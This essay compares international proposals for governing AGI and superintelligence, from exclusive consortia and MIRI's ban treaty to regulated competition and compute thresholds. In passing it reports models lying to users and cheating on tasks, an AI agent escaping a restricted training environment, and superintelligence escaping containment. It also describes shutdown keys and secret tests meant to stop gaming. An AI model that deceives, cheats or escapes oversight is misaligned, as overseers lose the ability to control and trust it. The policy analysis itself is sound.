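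Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology when foreign participation is one of its goals. It is weaker evidence about how a country would treat AGI. Armed forces built their own satellite systems, so votes in Intelsat gave allies no say over American military power, and nobody could have used Intelsat's satellites to disarm other countries. An American government that agreed with MacAskill about AGI would have much stronger reasons to keep control. But its allies would have more to bargain with than they did in 1964, because the United States cannot yet replace the chipmaking equipment of the Dutch company ASML.

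The other founders would join mainly because, if the United States built AGI alone, they would have little control over it and no guaranteed share of the benefits. Countries outside the project would be in an even weaker position. Those in good standing could buy access to some models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Half of the reserved shares would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If every country qualified, India would receive just under 1%, and most small countries would receive less than 0.1%.

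Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. China could join as an ordinary member, but even if it bought the entire 23%, it could not block a major decision. It might still prefer having access to being excluded. But the promise about sovereignty would be very hard to enforce against a coalition that had superintelligence.

### Belfield's partnership and its chip agreement

Belfield's proposed partnership would give allies no formal votes. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per country, and voting partly weighted by contributions, as at the International Monetary Fund, and concludes that each would risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. The United States would instead make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, who could withdraw if they objected. The computers would be in the United States, and its security agencies would protect them.

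The right to withdraw is useful while the project needs a country's chips, money or scientists. It would be much less useful once the project had built AGI, when allies would most need protection. Under Forethought's proposal, founding members would at least have votes, and perhaps part of the key. Belfield does suggest that the partnership could send finished models to licensed organisations in member countries, much as a central uranium enrichment plant could supply fuel to power stations. An ally would then still have a working copy if relations broke down, but thieves would have more places to steal the models from.

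Belfield ranks allied, national and private projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgments and are not based on measurements. One of the better arguments is that an adversary would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because an American leader could not easily win over allies and companies in secret. The adversary would be less reassured if the United States ran the project alone and had all the computers.

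Belfield is also more doubtful than MacAskill about the allies' threats. The allies could in principle build a rival project with Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap Canadian, French and Scandinavian energy. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence against China, and Belfield doubts that Britain or France could replace it. The threat might persuade the United States to consult its allies more seriously, but it seems less likely to win them control over AGI.

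Outside the partnership, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would export large numbers of advanced chips only to countries whose AI safeguards an international agency had approved. Countries could not rely on stockpiles for long, because new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive. A basic register of advanced chips would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

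Later chips could include hardware that lets a frontier training run start only after several parties approve it cryptographically. Belfield suggests this to discourage smuggling, but it might suit the founders of Forethought's proposed project better than a kill switch, because they could refuse a dangerous run in advance without shutting down or destroying the machines.

The agreement would be hard to combine with an exclusive project. It offers countries chips in return for following its rules, but once Belfield's partnership began to absorb the remaining private and national projects, chipmakers might sell their newest chips only to the partnership. Countries outside it would then lose their reward even if they had followed every rule. Belfield also expects the agreement to encourage smuggling, new chip industries and research into methods that need less computation. Such research could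 undermine both proposals, which Belfield acknowledges would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly.

### Doubts at Forethought

MacAskill has become less sure of his plan since first writing it, and gives two reasons in Forethought's newsletter edition. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, which would make a long lead and a pause less valuable. He also thinks it more likely that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. He still tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but worries that it would be more bureaucratic and concentrate more power than well-regulated private development. Forethought does not plan to continue most of this work.

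In Forethought's earlier *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and another colleague, Tom Davidson, conclude that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good, although they are very uncertain. They argue that competing companies have the expertise to expose one another's misconduct, and that they sell their best systems widely because a rival will if they do not. A single project would have no rivals to check it in these ways, so any limits would have to come from its rules, which it could change. They also expect China to respond by combining its own projects and trying harder to steal model weights, so the West might gain little time.

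Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a single project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. MacAskill answers that other governments would hold switches and parts of the key. A purely American project could not offer that protection. However, he thinks the United States might refuse the switches, and his treaty does not require it to accept either safeguard.

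## The proposal to ban superintelligence with no exempt developer

MAGIC and Forethought's allied project would both eventually let someone build the most powerful AI. Other proposals would ban everyone, including an international laboratory, from building superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They reject a joint global project because nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

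### The case against an exemption

Engineers cannot write goals directly into a model's weights or say with confidence how it will act in unfamiliar situations. Current models sometimes lie to users or cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts, which MIRI takes as a sign that training does not reliably produce the goals people want. An international laboratory would face the same problems. It might guard its models better than a company does and would have less reason to hurry, but the treaty that founded it would not protect anyone if the laboratory built a system that had the wrong goals and could overpower people.

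Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares superintelligence with the first atomic test in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and went ahead only after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. They could calculate this because they understood the physics. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, so a consortium would have to proceed without one.

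MIRI reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. If a consortium's caution halved that risk, the remaining 5% would still be far more than any regulator would accept from a nuclear plant. The 10% figure is an opinion, so this calculation is only illustrative. But the argument against exempting a consortium also holds at much lower estimates, as long as caution cannot make the risk negligible when developers don't understand the AI they are building.

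The limit in the 2023 treaty drafts is also hard to set. If it is low enough to be safe, countries with important projects of their own will resent MAGIC, the one laboratory allowed to exceed it. If it is higher, exceeding it may not be safe even for MAGIC. A government would find it easier to persuade its citizens that a technology is too dangerous for anyone to build than that it is too dangerous for them but acceptable in a laboratory they cannot enter.

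This dilemma assumes that the danger depends only on the model, but some of it depends on who has the model. A few high-security laboratories study viruses that no government would allow in an ordinary one, and a careful laboratory might similarly be able to study some models safely that a careless company could not. The dilemma is therefore fairly weak for models somewhat beyond today's, if their main dangers are theft and misuse. It is much stronger for superintelligence, which might escape any containment. The objection thus applies less to an exemption with a ceiling, like the one in the TAISC draft, than to MAGIC's unlimited one.

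### Whether going slowly would be enough

With no competitors, MAGIC could go slowly and stop when necessary, but only if it had some warning before the dangerous step. MIRI points out that researchers cannot reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities. It also expects the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If that is right, MAGIC would learn little about those systems from years of success with weaker ones. If the same problems appear earlier in milder forms, researchers would learn a great deal by going slowly. Much of the disagreement about the exemption is over which of these is true, and experiments on weaker models cannot fully settle it.

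MacAskill hopes that AI systems will do much of the safety research, which MIRI also doubts. Early AGIs may not be able to solve the safety problems quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. The early systems would also have to be already aligned, or controllable despite being misaligned, and MIRI thinks each is unlikely. It concedes that the approach might work for developers much more cautious than today's, but considers it an irresponsible gamble.

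MIRI has a weaker answer to the possibility that the ban fails. It admits that leaders may have to choose between the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence and the risk of abandoning the agreement to build it themselves. By then, a consortium would have experienced staff, secure data centres and years of work on safer designs, while governments that had only enforced a ban would be starting in a hurry. But anyone who stole the consortium's work could build superintelligence sooner, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

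A statement of late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely, along with strong public support. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, responded that a ban would itself lead to a consortium. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Ball asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. He argues that governments, which already have armies and police, would need an approved place to do so, and he calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

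MIRI's suggested conditions for lifting the ban partly address Ball's objection. They include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Researchers might get much of that evidence from theory and weaker systems. But MIRI also lists a "globally-monitored AI development project", which is close to what Ball predicted. MIRI would allow a joint project at the end of the ban, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues would set one up at the beginning.

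### What MIRI would halt

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a fuller legal text, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman cognitive performance to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the treaty would also prohibit activities that materially advance toward superintelligence. Anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build it.

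The ban would cover training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for MAGIC's proposed monopoly, and some research on better algorithms. MIRI wants the ban to take effect before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Several models had already passed this limit in 2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times as much computation as the limit allows. MIRI has therefore chosen the low limit in the dilemma above, and accepts that countries may resent it. It expects the halt might have to last for decades. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so it wants the two countries to lead the agreement and bring in the rest of the world.

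In 2025 MIRI thought its plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that further AI progress could weaken it. Once a model can do much of AI research, stopping new training runs is not enough. Governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would take more intrusive monitoring than the agreement provides.

The treaty would let its members use force as a last resort. If sanctions and other pressure failed, or if there were no time for them, a member could sabotage another country's AI development, seize its chips or destroy its data centres. It would have to explain the action publicly and stop once the threat had ended. Members could use these powers even against countries that had not signed. The draft bases them on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but many international lawyers reject pre-emptive attacks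 on threats that are not imminent. An exempt consortium would make such an attack still harder to justify, because the attackers would be funding a similar project themselves.

### What the agency could permit

The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency, which would inspect AI development but not carry it out. Its executive council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. The council could make exceptions by a two-thirds vote for activities that the agency's director-general considered safe. The draft mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but does not limit exceptions to these. An exception could allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's supervision.

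A plan with no exempt developer would still exempt particular activities, and in principle any company or laboratory could apply for an exemption. This is similar to a licensing system, but with a strong presumption against large training runs and a regulator that does not compete with the applicants. The director-general would still have to judge whether a proposed system was safe, which is probably manageable for a medical model that reads scans but much harder for a general-purpose model. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that it is difficult to tell benign AI from dangerous AI.

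The voting rules need revision because no country has a veto, so the ten elected members could approve an exception even if the United States, China and the other three permanent members all objected. MIRI's shorter agreement avoids this by starting with a council of only the United States and China, an arrangement those two governments would presumably prefer.

It would also take fewer votes to raise the limit for everyone than to approve one exception. If the agency's staff proposed a higher limit and the council could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a simple majority of the members present and voting could pass it. The council can meet with ten members, so six votes might be enough, whereas a single supervised run would need ten. Permission to build superintelligence would be far harder to get, because it would require changing the treaty's main prohibition. Any one member could block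 that change, even after all the others had concluded that the alignment problem was solved.

### Which safety research could continue

Researchers could study existing models and train small ones freely. They would need the agency's approval for medium-sized training runs, and under MIRI's agreement inspectors would check that these used only approved methods. These rules would allow interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, and much other work on alignment.

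New training methods would be harder for the agency to judge. The draft treaty restricts research that makes frontier models more capable or more efficient, and the agency would decide whether to ban each kind or allow it under monitoring. Alignment research often produces such improvements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop this method, which also made chatbots much more useful. The agency would have to decide whether a similar discovery was mainly a safety technique or a step toward superintelligence.

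The treaty also restricts research on approaches to AI other than machine learning. This could affect some of the alternative designs that MAGIC would exist to study. MIRI's reason for the restriction is that a new approach might need so little computing power that nobody could detect it. But if safe superintelligence needs a fundamentally different design, the agency might have to prohibit the research that would eventually let it lift the ban on superintelligence.

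Member countries would have to pay for inspections, but their contributions to alignment research would be voluntary. This seems like a mistake, because the plan depends on that research to end the halt. Governments might fund it anyway, but they would have less reason to once the immediate danger had receded.

### Andrea Miotti's change of proposal

Andrea Miotti has supported both a ban with no exempt developer and an exemption for MAGIC. The 2023 MAGIC paper, which he co-wrote with Hausenloy and colleagues, describes its aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". The September 2025 version of Miotti and Wasil's paper, which lists only Miotti as author, still exempts only MAGIC from the limit.

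Two months later, *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) said that "no country, no company, and no person" knew how to control superintelligence. In June 2026, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) called an international prohibition "the only solution" and named no exempt developer. That September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot". Bills in the United States and Britain now seek such a ban, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

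Miotti's public case no longer includes the consortium, but these texts do not show that he has rejected it. MAGIC would have had a monopoly on all training above a set amount of computation, while the ban he describes in *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, covers systems that could outsmart and overpower people. Someone could consistently support both that ban and an international laboratory for weaker systems. His diagnosis is not new. The paper for the 2023 summit already conceded that experts did not know how to show an advanced system was safe, though he drew a different conclusion from that at the time.

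In the June article, Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an agreement with other countries. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it. He argues that a system able to overpower any government's security forces would threaten every country, even the one that built it. Browne makes almost the same argument. This reasoning should persuade a government that believes superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but a government that thought it could control such a system would have a very strong interest in building one first.

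Miotti's precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, which fits a ban without exceptions poorly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the MIRI draft cites, is a closer match because it lets none of its 193 members keep a chemical arsenal. But chemical weapons had limited military value by the time countries gave them up, and they offered nothing comparable to the economic gains that governments expect from AI.

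### Yann LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the methods behind modern AI, rejects the premise of both the ban and the consortium. In May 2024 he wrote that researchers needed at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control systems smarter than people. He compared the concern to worrying in 1925 about how to control aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at close to the speed of sound. Making such aircraft very safe took decades of engineering and gradual refinement, which nobody could have done before the jet engine existed.

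The remark about the cat now looks outdated. Miotti notes that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. The comparison with aircraft is still a serious argument, since engineers usually learn to make a machine safe by building it and correcting its faults. If the same is true of superintelligence, a ban would delay the experience needed to make it safe, and a careful consortium might be a good place to gain that experience. MIRI replies that aircraft engineers could investigate a crash and build a better aircraft, but there might be nobody left to do so after a failure with superintelligence.

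## The proposal to keep several developers under shared rules

MAGIC, Forethought's project and MIRI's ban would all stop companies from competing to build frontier AI. The remaining proposal would let them compete under regulation. Its supporters want many of the benefits claimed for a monopoly, such as outside testing and time for safety research, but they think the law can require these of several developers at once. They also worry about the power a single developer would have. OpenAI's November 2026 post *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

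The most prominent supporters run companies that a monopoly would close or absorb. David Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. The supporters' conflict of interest is a good reason to check what duties each plan would impose. But the position does not depend on the companies, since academics proposed versions of it before the companies did.

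### Bostrom's open global investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AGI to one or more corporations that sell shares worldwide and follow the host government's rules. The industry is already fairly close to this model. Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded when he wrote the paper, and Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares now trade as well.

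In Bostrom's hypothetical example, a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy class A shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy class B or C. Founders who kept 1% of the shares as class C would have 91% of the votes if all the other shares were class A (1,000 votes out of 1,099 for every hundred shares). Bostrom hopes that many people will share control, but the model does not require this.

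Its main attraction is that property rights are old and well enforced, whereas a treaty organisation for AGI would be new. Investors in many countries, some of them powerful, would lose money if the United States seized the company. Bostrom also suggests a technical protection. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and periodically send a signed message to the data centres, which would stop working if too few messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to stop sending before the machines shut down. This avoids a weakness of MacAskill's plan, in which a single leader might be able to use the kill switches alone.

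Bostrom's main argument against an American government project is that it would exclude the 95.8% of people who are not American. He measures the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same share and close to 1 when one person has everything. A project that all Americans owned equally would score about 0.96, while he estimates that share ownership worldwide scores 0.90 to 0.92. But the nine founding countries of Forethought's project have about 9% of the world's people, and the same formula gives about 0.91 if all their citizens have equal stakes. On this measure, open investment is more equal than a national project but not clearly more equal than an allied one.

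A project like CERN would include more countries, but Bostrom thinks it would be slow to set up, expensive for governments and hard to secure, especially if some of its staff had diplomatic protection. Intelsat is closer to his model, since its members invested money and expected a return, but a corporation could start sooner and raise private money too. Other countries might still prefer a new Intelsat because it would probably seem more legitimate than a foreign company and its profits could escape American tax.

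Without a ban, any of these projects could face rivals, as Intelsat did when the Soviet Union set up its own network, Intersputnik. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several should develop AGI. He suggests that if the United States wanted only one, it could license a single company and press other countries to ban the rest, which would create most of the problems of an exclusive consortium. He accepts that China might close its own projects for an intergovernmental body but not for an American company. That is an advantage of the consortium, provided China would agree to close its projects at all.

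The version with several companies depends on regulation. The host government could block a product or halt development until a company met safety standards, and other countries could keep the company out of their markets. Bostrom doubts that ordinary rule-making could keep up with an intelligence explosion, so he suggests that governments might need representatives inside the company. He leaves the content of the standards to governments, so his model mostly covers who should own the developers, and another proposal would have to determine how careful they must be.

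### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The organization would check that a country's laws and regulators met an agreed international safety standard, and the country would regulate its own developers. Other countries could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries advanced chips.

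Ho, Trager and colleagues describe similar arrangements in other industries. Countries keep out flights from places without certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering, and many countries that are not full members follow them because they see an advantage in it.

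Under certification, any company in a certified country could build frontier AI if it followed that country's rules. The country's government would decide whether a company had broken them and what the penalty should be. A government that ignored violations could lose its certificate and, as a result, part of its trade. This is less intrusive than sending international inspectors into every data centre, so governments might accept it more readily.

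The threat of lost trade is weakest against the United States and China, the countries that matter most. A small country could hardly afford to lose the American market, but few governments would stop importing everything that American or Chinese companies make with AI. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a model that a government trained for its armed forces. Ho and colleagues add that international bodies tend to set standards slowly. A small group of countries could set them faster, but might then find it harder to recruit the others.

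### Hassabis's standards body

In the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent testing before release and a single US-led body that could restrict access to dangerous models. They disagreed about how much power the government should have.

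Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in July. He wants a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private watchdog that the American securities industry pays for and a federal agency supervises. Any organisation could build frontier AI. The standards body would choose benchmarks, and a developer whose model scored highly enough would become a "Frontier Lab".

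At first, these labs would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The body would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. It would update the tests perhaps every three months and eventually write its own secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Hassabis wanted most board members to be independent and hoped the body would be operating by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

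Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Barring a model from deployment is the only penalty Hassabis names. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry, but his plan gives the new body no comparable power. The penalty would not affect a company that trained a dangerous model and used it only for its own research. The body could coordinate a slowdown if the risks became serious enough, but Hassabis does not explain who could order one or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. The rules could also cover foreign and open-weight models, although a ban on deployment would do little to stop people from downloading them.

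### Amodei's legislation

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a regulator with more legal force. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, would require developers to test their models, publish a summary of the results and hire at least one independent evaluator. Any company that met these requirements could build frontier AI, but a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft could block a release.

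Anthropic's draft bill from October would let the agency block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Officials would have to estimate harm that had not yet happened, and a company could easily dispute the estimate because the tests are so unreliable.

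Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed that companies give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. The evaluators would examine the training process as well as finished models, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) partly answers this objection by making embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, general pacing of the frontier, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

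Amodei's proposed speed limit resembles the pause that MacAskill wants a monopoly for. It would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as Parekh notes, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Older models could presumably keep helping during the wait, so research would continue without the newest model's extra speed. The rule would still provide a wait of two or three months after each new model without closing any company.

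The rule would be hard to enforce without the embedded evaluators, because officials would need to know how a company used its models internally. Amodei calls the plan an early outline, so Congress would still have to settle the definitions and penalties.

### Altman and Brockman's limits on capability

In a November post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, propose that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and that nobody pass a limit without first demonstrating adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were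 doing.

Any company could build up to the limit, but the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a violator. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is harsh on the principle but fair to the proposal as it stands, since it gives nobody the power to set or enforce a limit.

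OpenAI's earlier framework, from June, had a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework described preemption, by which federal law overrides state law, in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that everything else depended on. If Congress enacted preemption first and the rest took years, companies could face less regulation than before.

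### What Ho and colleagues concluded about joint projects

Countries could also regulate several companies while running a joint project that has no monopoly. Ho and colleagues considered two such projects in 2023 and were unsure about both. (Four of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI.) One, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would develop or buy advanced AI and give more countries access to it. It would need powerful systems to affect international stability, but sharing them could spread dangerous technology, and the paper found it unclear whether a Collaborative could achieve the first without causing the second. Ho and colleagues also doubted that access alone would do much for countries without the education and infrastructure to use the technology.

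They also doubted that a joint AI Safety Project would be the best way to do safety research. Companies might deny the project access to their models for fear of theft, and it might take safety researchers away from the laboratories that build frontier AI.

These doubts about the Safety Project are weak objections to an exclusive consortium, because it would build the frontier models itself and employ the safety researchers in the same place. The conflict between sharing and security is a bigger problem, because MAGIC is supposed to spread its benefits to every member. Ho and colleagues also suggest that countries could get access to a joint developer's technology as a reward for accepting common safety rules, which would fit the regulatory approach well.

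### Whether common rules would end the race

Supporters of a monopoly reply that companies under common rules would still gain by moving first. The rules would set a minimum, and a company that did more would fall behind one that did not. Bostrom, who is neutral on the number of developers, acknowledges this problem and adds that if one company declines to sell a harmful product, another may sell one instead.

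The company leaders answer that caution puts a company at a disadvantage mainly when its rivals are not cautious too. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment. Altman and Brockman say this came "at a real competitive cost", which would have been much smaller if every company had had to stop. Amodei similarly expects that companies could coordinate their pace to gain time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. He acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally prevents rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

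This is a good answer for some rules but not others. Under Amodei's speed limit, the wait would presumably start when each company finished its model, so the first to finish would still be the first to use its model for research. Every company would lose the same 60 to 90 days and would still have a reason to hurry beforehand. Altman and Brockman's limit would do more to discourage hurrying, because the leader would have to stop on reaching it. But its rivals would catch up while it waited, so when the limit rose, several companies might start level and the race could be closer than before. A monopoly would avoid both the incentive to hurry and the closer race.

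A regulator could do better by keeping the limit in place until every company near it had adequate safeguards. It would need to know almost as much as the developers, and embedding evaluators in the companies might make that possible. Common rules could then probably provide most of the caution that a monopoly would, as long as evaluators can measure the risk. They would work less well for decisions that are hard to write into a rule, such as whether to abandon a powerful design because nobody understands it well enough. Companies would make those decisions themselves, under pressure from their competitors.

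Foreign competitors are a problem for both this approach and an American-led consortium. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety, but he rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. If Lifland is right about the time needed, American regulation would not be enough, and neither would Forethought's project unless China joined it or agreed to slow down too.

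## Can the reserved frontier be defined and kept up to date?

A government that bans frontier AI development outside one laboratory has to tell its companies which projects are now illegal. Common rules for several developers also need a definition of frontier AI, but a mistake in that definition usually leads to some extra testing for a company. Under a monopoly, the same mistake could close a harmless business or allow a dangerous project to continue. Most proposals define the frontier by a compute threshold, and the highest proposed threshold is a million times the lowest.

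### The lines in the proposals

Hausenloy and colleagues call MAGIC's lower limit the Frontier Threshold and its higher one the Horizon Threshold. Scholefield and colleagues collected the figures from several other plans and laws.

| Plan or law | Training computation, in FLOP | Effect above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's draft prohibition treaty | 10²¹ | Ban for everyone |
| MIRI's agreement | 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
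| | 10²⁴ | Ban for everyone |
| TAISC draft | 10²³ | Joint laboratory only |
| | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban for everyone |
| MAGIC | Frontier Threshold, below 10²⁴ | National monitoring and audits |
| | Horizon Threshold, 10²⁴ | MAGIC only |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of "systemic risk", with extra duties |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) | 10²⁶ | Reporting to the government |
| Forethought's treaty | 10²⁷ | The project, or a developer it approves |
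| *A Narrow Path* | Partly by ability | Bans on AI that improves other AI or can escape its computers |

The treaty drafts that ban training mostly set lower training-run thresholds than the laws that only add duties, even though a ban does more harm to a company that should have been exempt. MIRI sets its threshold low because, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and setting the threshold too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Forethought's much higher threshold leaves companies more room but rests on the assumption that dangerous models will need very large runs.

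Belfield describes frontier systems as those whose training runs are larger than any yet carried out, which meant 10²⁶ FLOP at the time of writing. Nobody has to revise a relative threshold like this. Read literally, though, it would cover only record-breaking runs, so once one developer had trained a model of a given size, everyone else could train one that large. The threshold would also only go up, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

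A treaty that counts operations has to specify how to count those done on numbers of different lengths. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits, so developers increasingly train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Two 8-bit operations are roughly as much work as one 16-bit operation. *Article II* of MIRI's draft treaty uses the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower its total by changing the number format.

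### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

Suppose that reaching a certain capability takes C₀ FLOP today, and that better algorithms divide this requirement by g every year. After t years the requirement is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

The answer depends largely on g, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. In an early measurement, OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020) reported in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that matching a well-known 2012 program for recognising objects in photographs took 44 times less computation by 2019, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about threefold a year.

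A more recent estimate is about sixfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, which allowed them to compare models that had never taken the same test. (Anson Ho, of Epoch AI, is not the Ho who compared international institutions in 2023.) They assumed that a model's capability on this scale is

capability = k log F + b

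where F is the training computation, k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each generation at several sizes with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

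At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about 4.6 × 10²⁴ in three years (10²⁷ divided by 216). A company could then use less than a hundredth of the permitted computation to build a model that Forethought's treaty had reserved for the international project.

The estimate is very uncertain. Estimates based on the three Llama generations range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and choosing the leading models differently gives about ninefold. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters. Its last column uses another limit in MIRI's draft, which would let anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half its top speed for a year, it would perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations.

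| Yearly gain (g) | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Time until 16 H100s could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.5 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 years |
| 9 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 years |
| 50 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²¹ | 2.1 years |

The last column probably makes the problem look worse than it is. Ho and colleagues assume that an improvement helps small and large training runs equally, and they did not have enough data to check. If the best new methods work mainly at large scale, small clusters will benefit less from them, and a threshold will stay useful for longer.

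Falling chip prices add to the effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Combined with a sixfold gain from algorithms, this divides the cost of a given capability by almost eight each year. At that rate, matching a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $2 million in three years.

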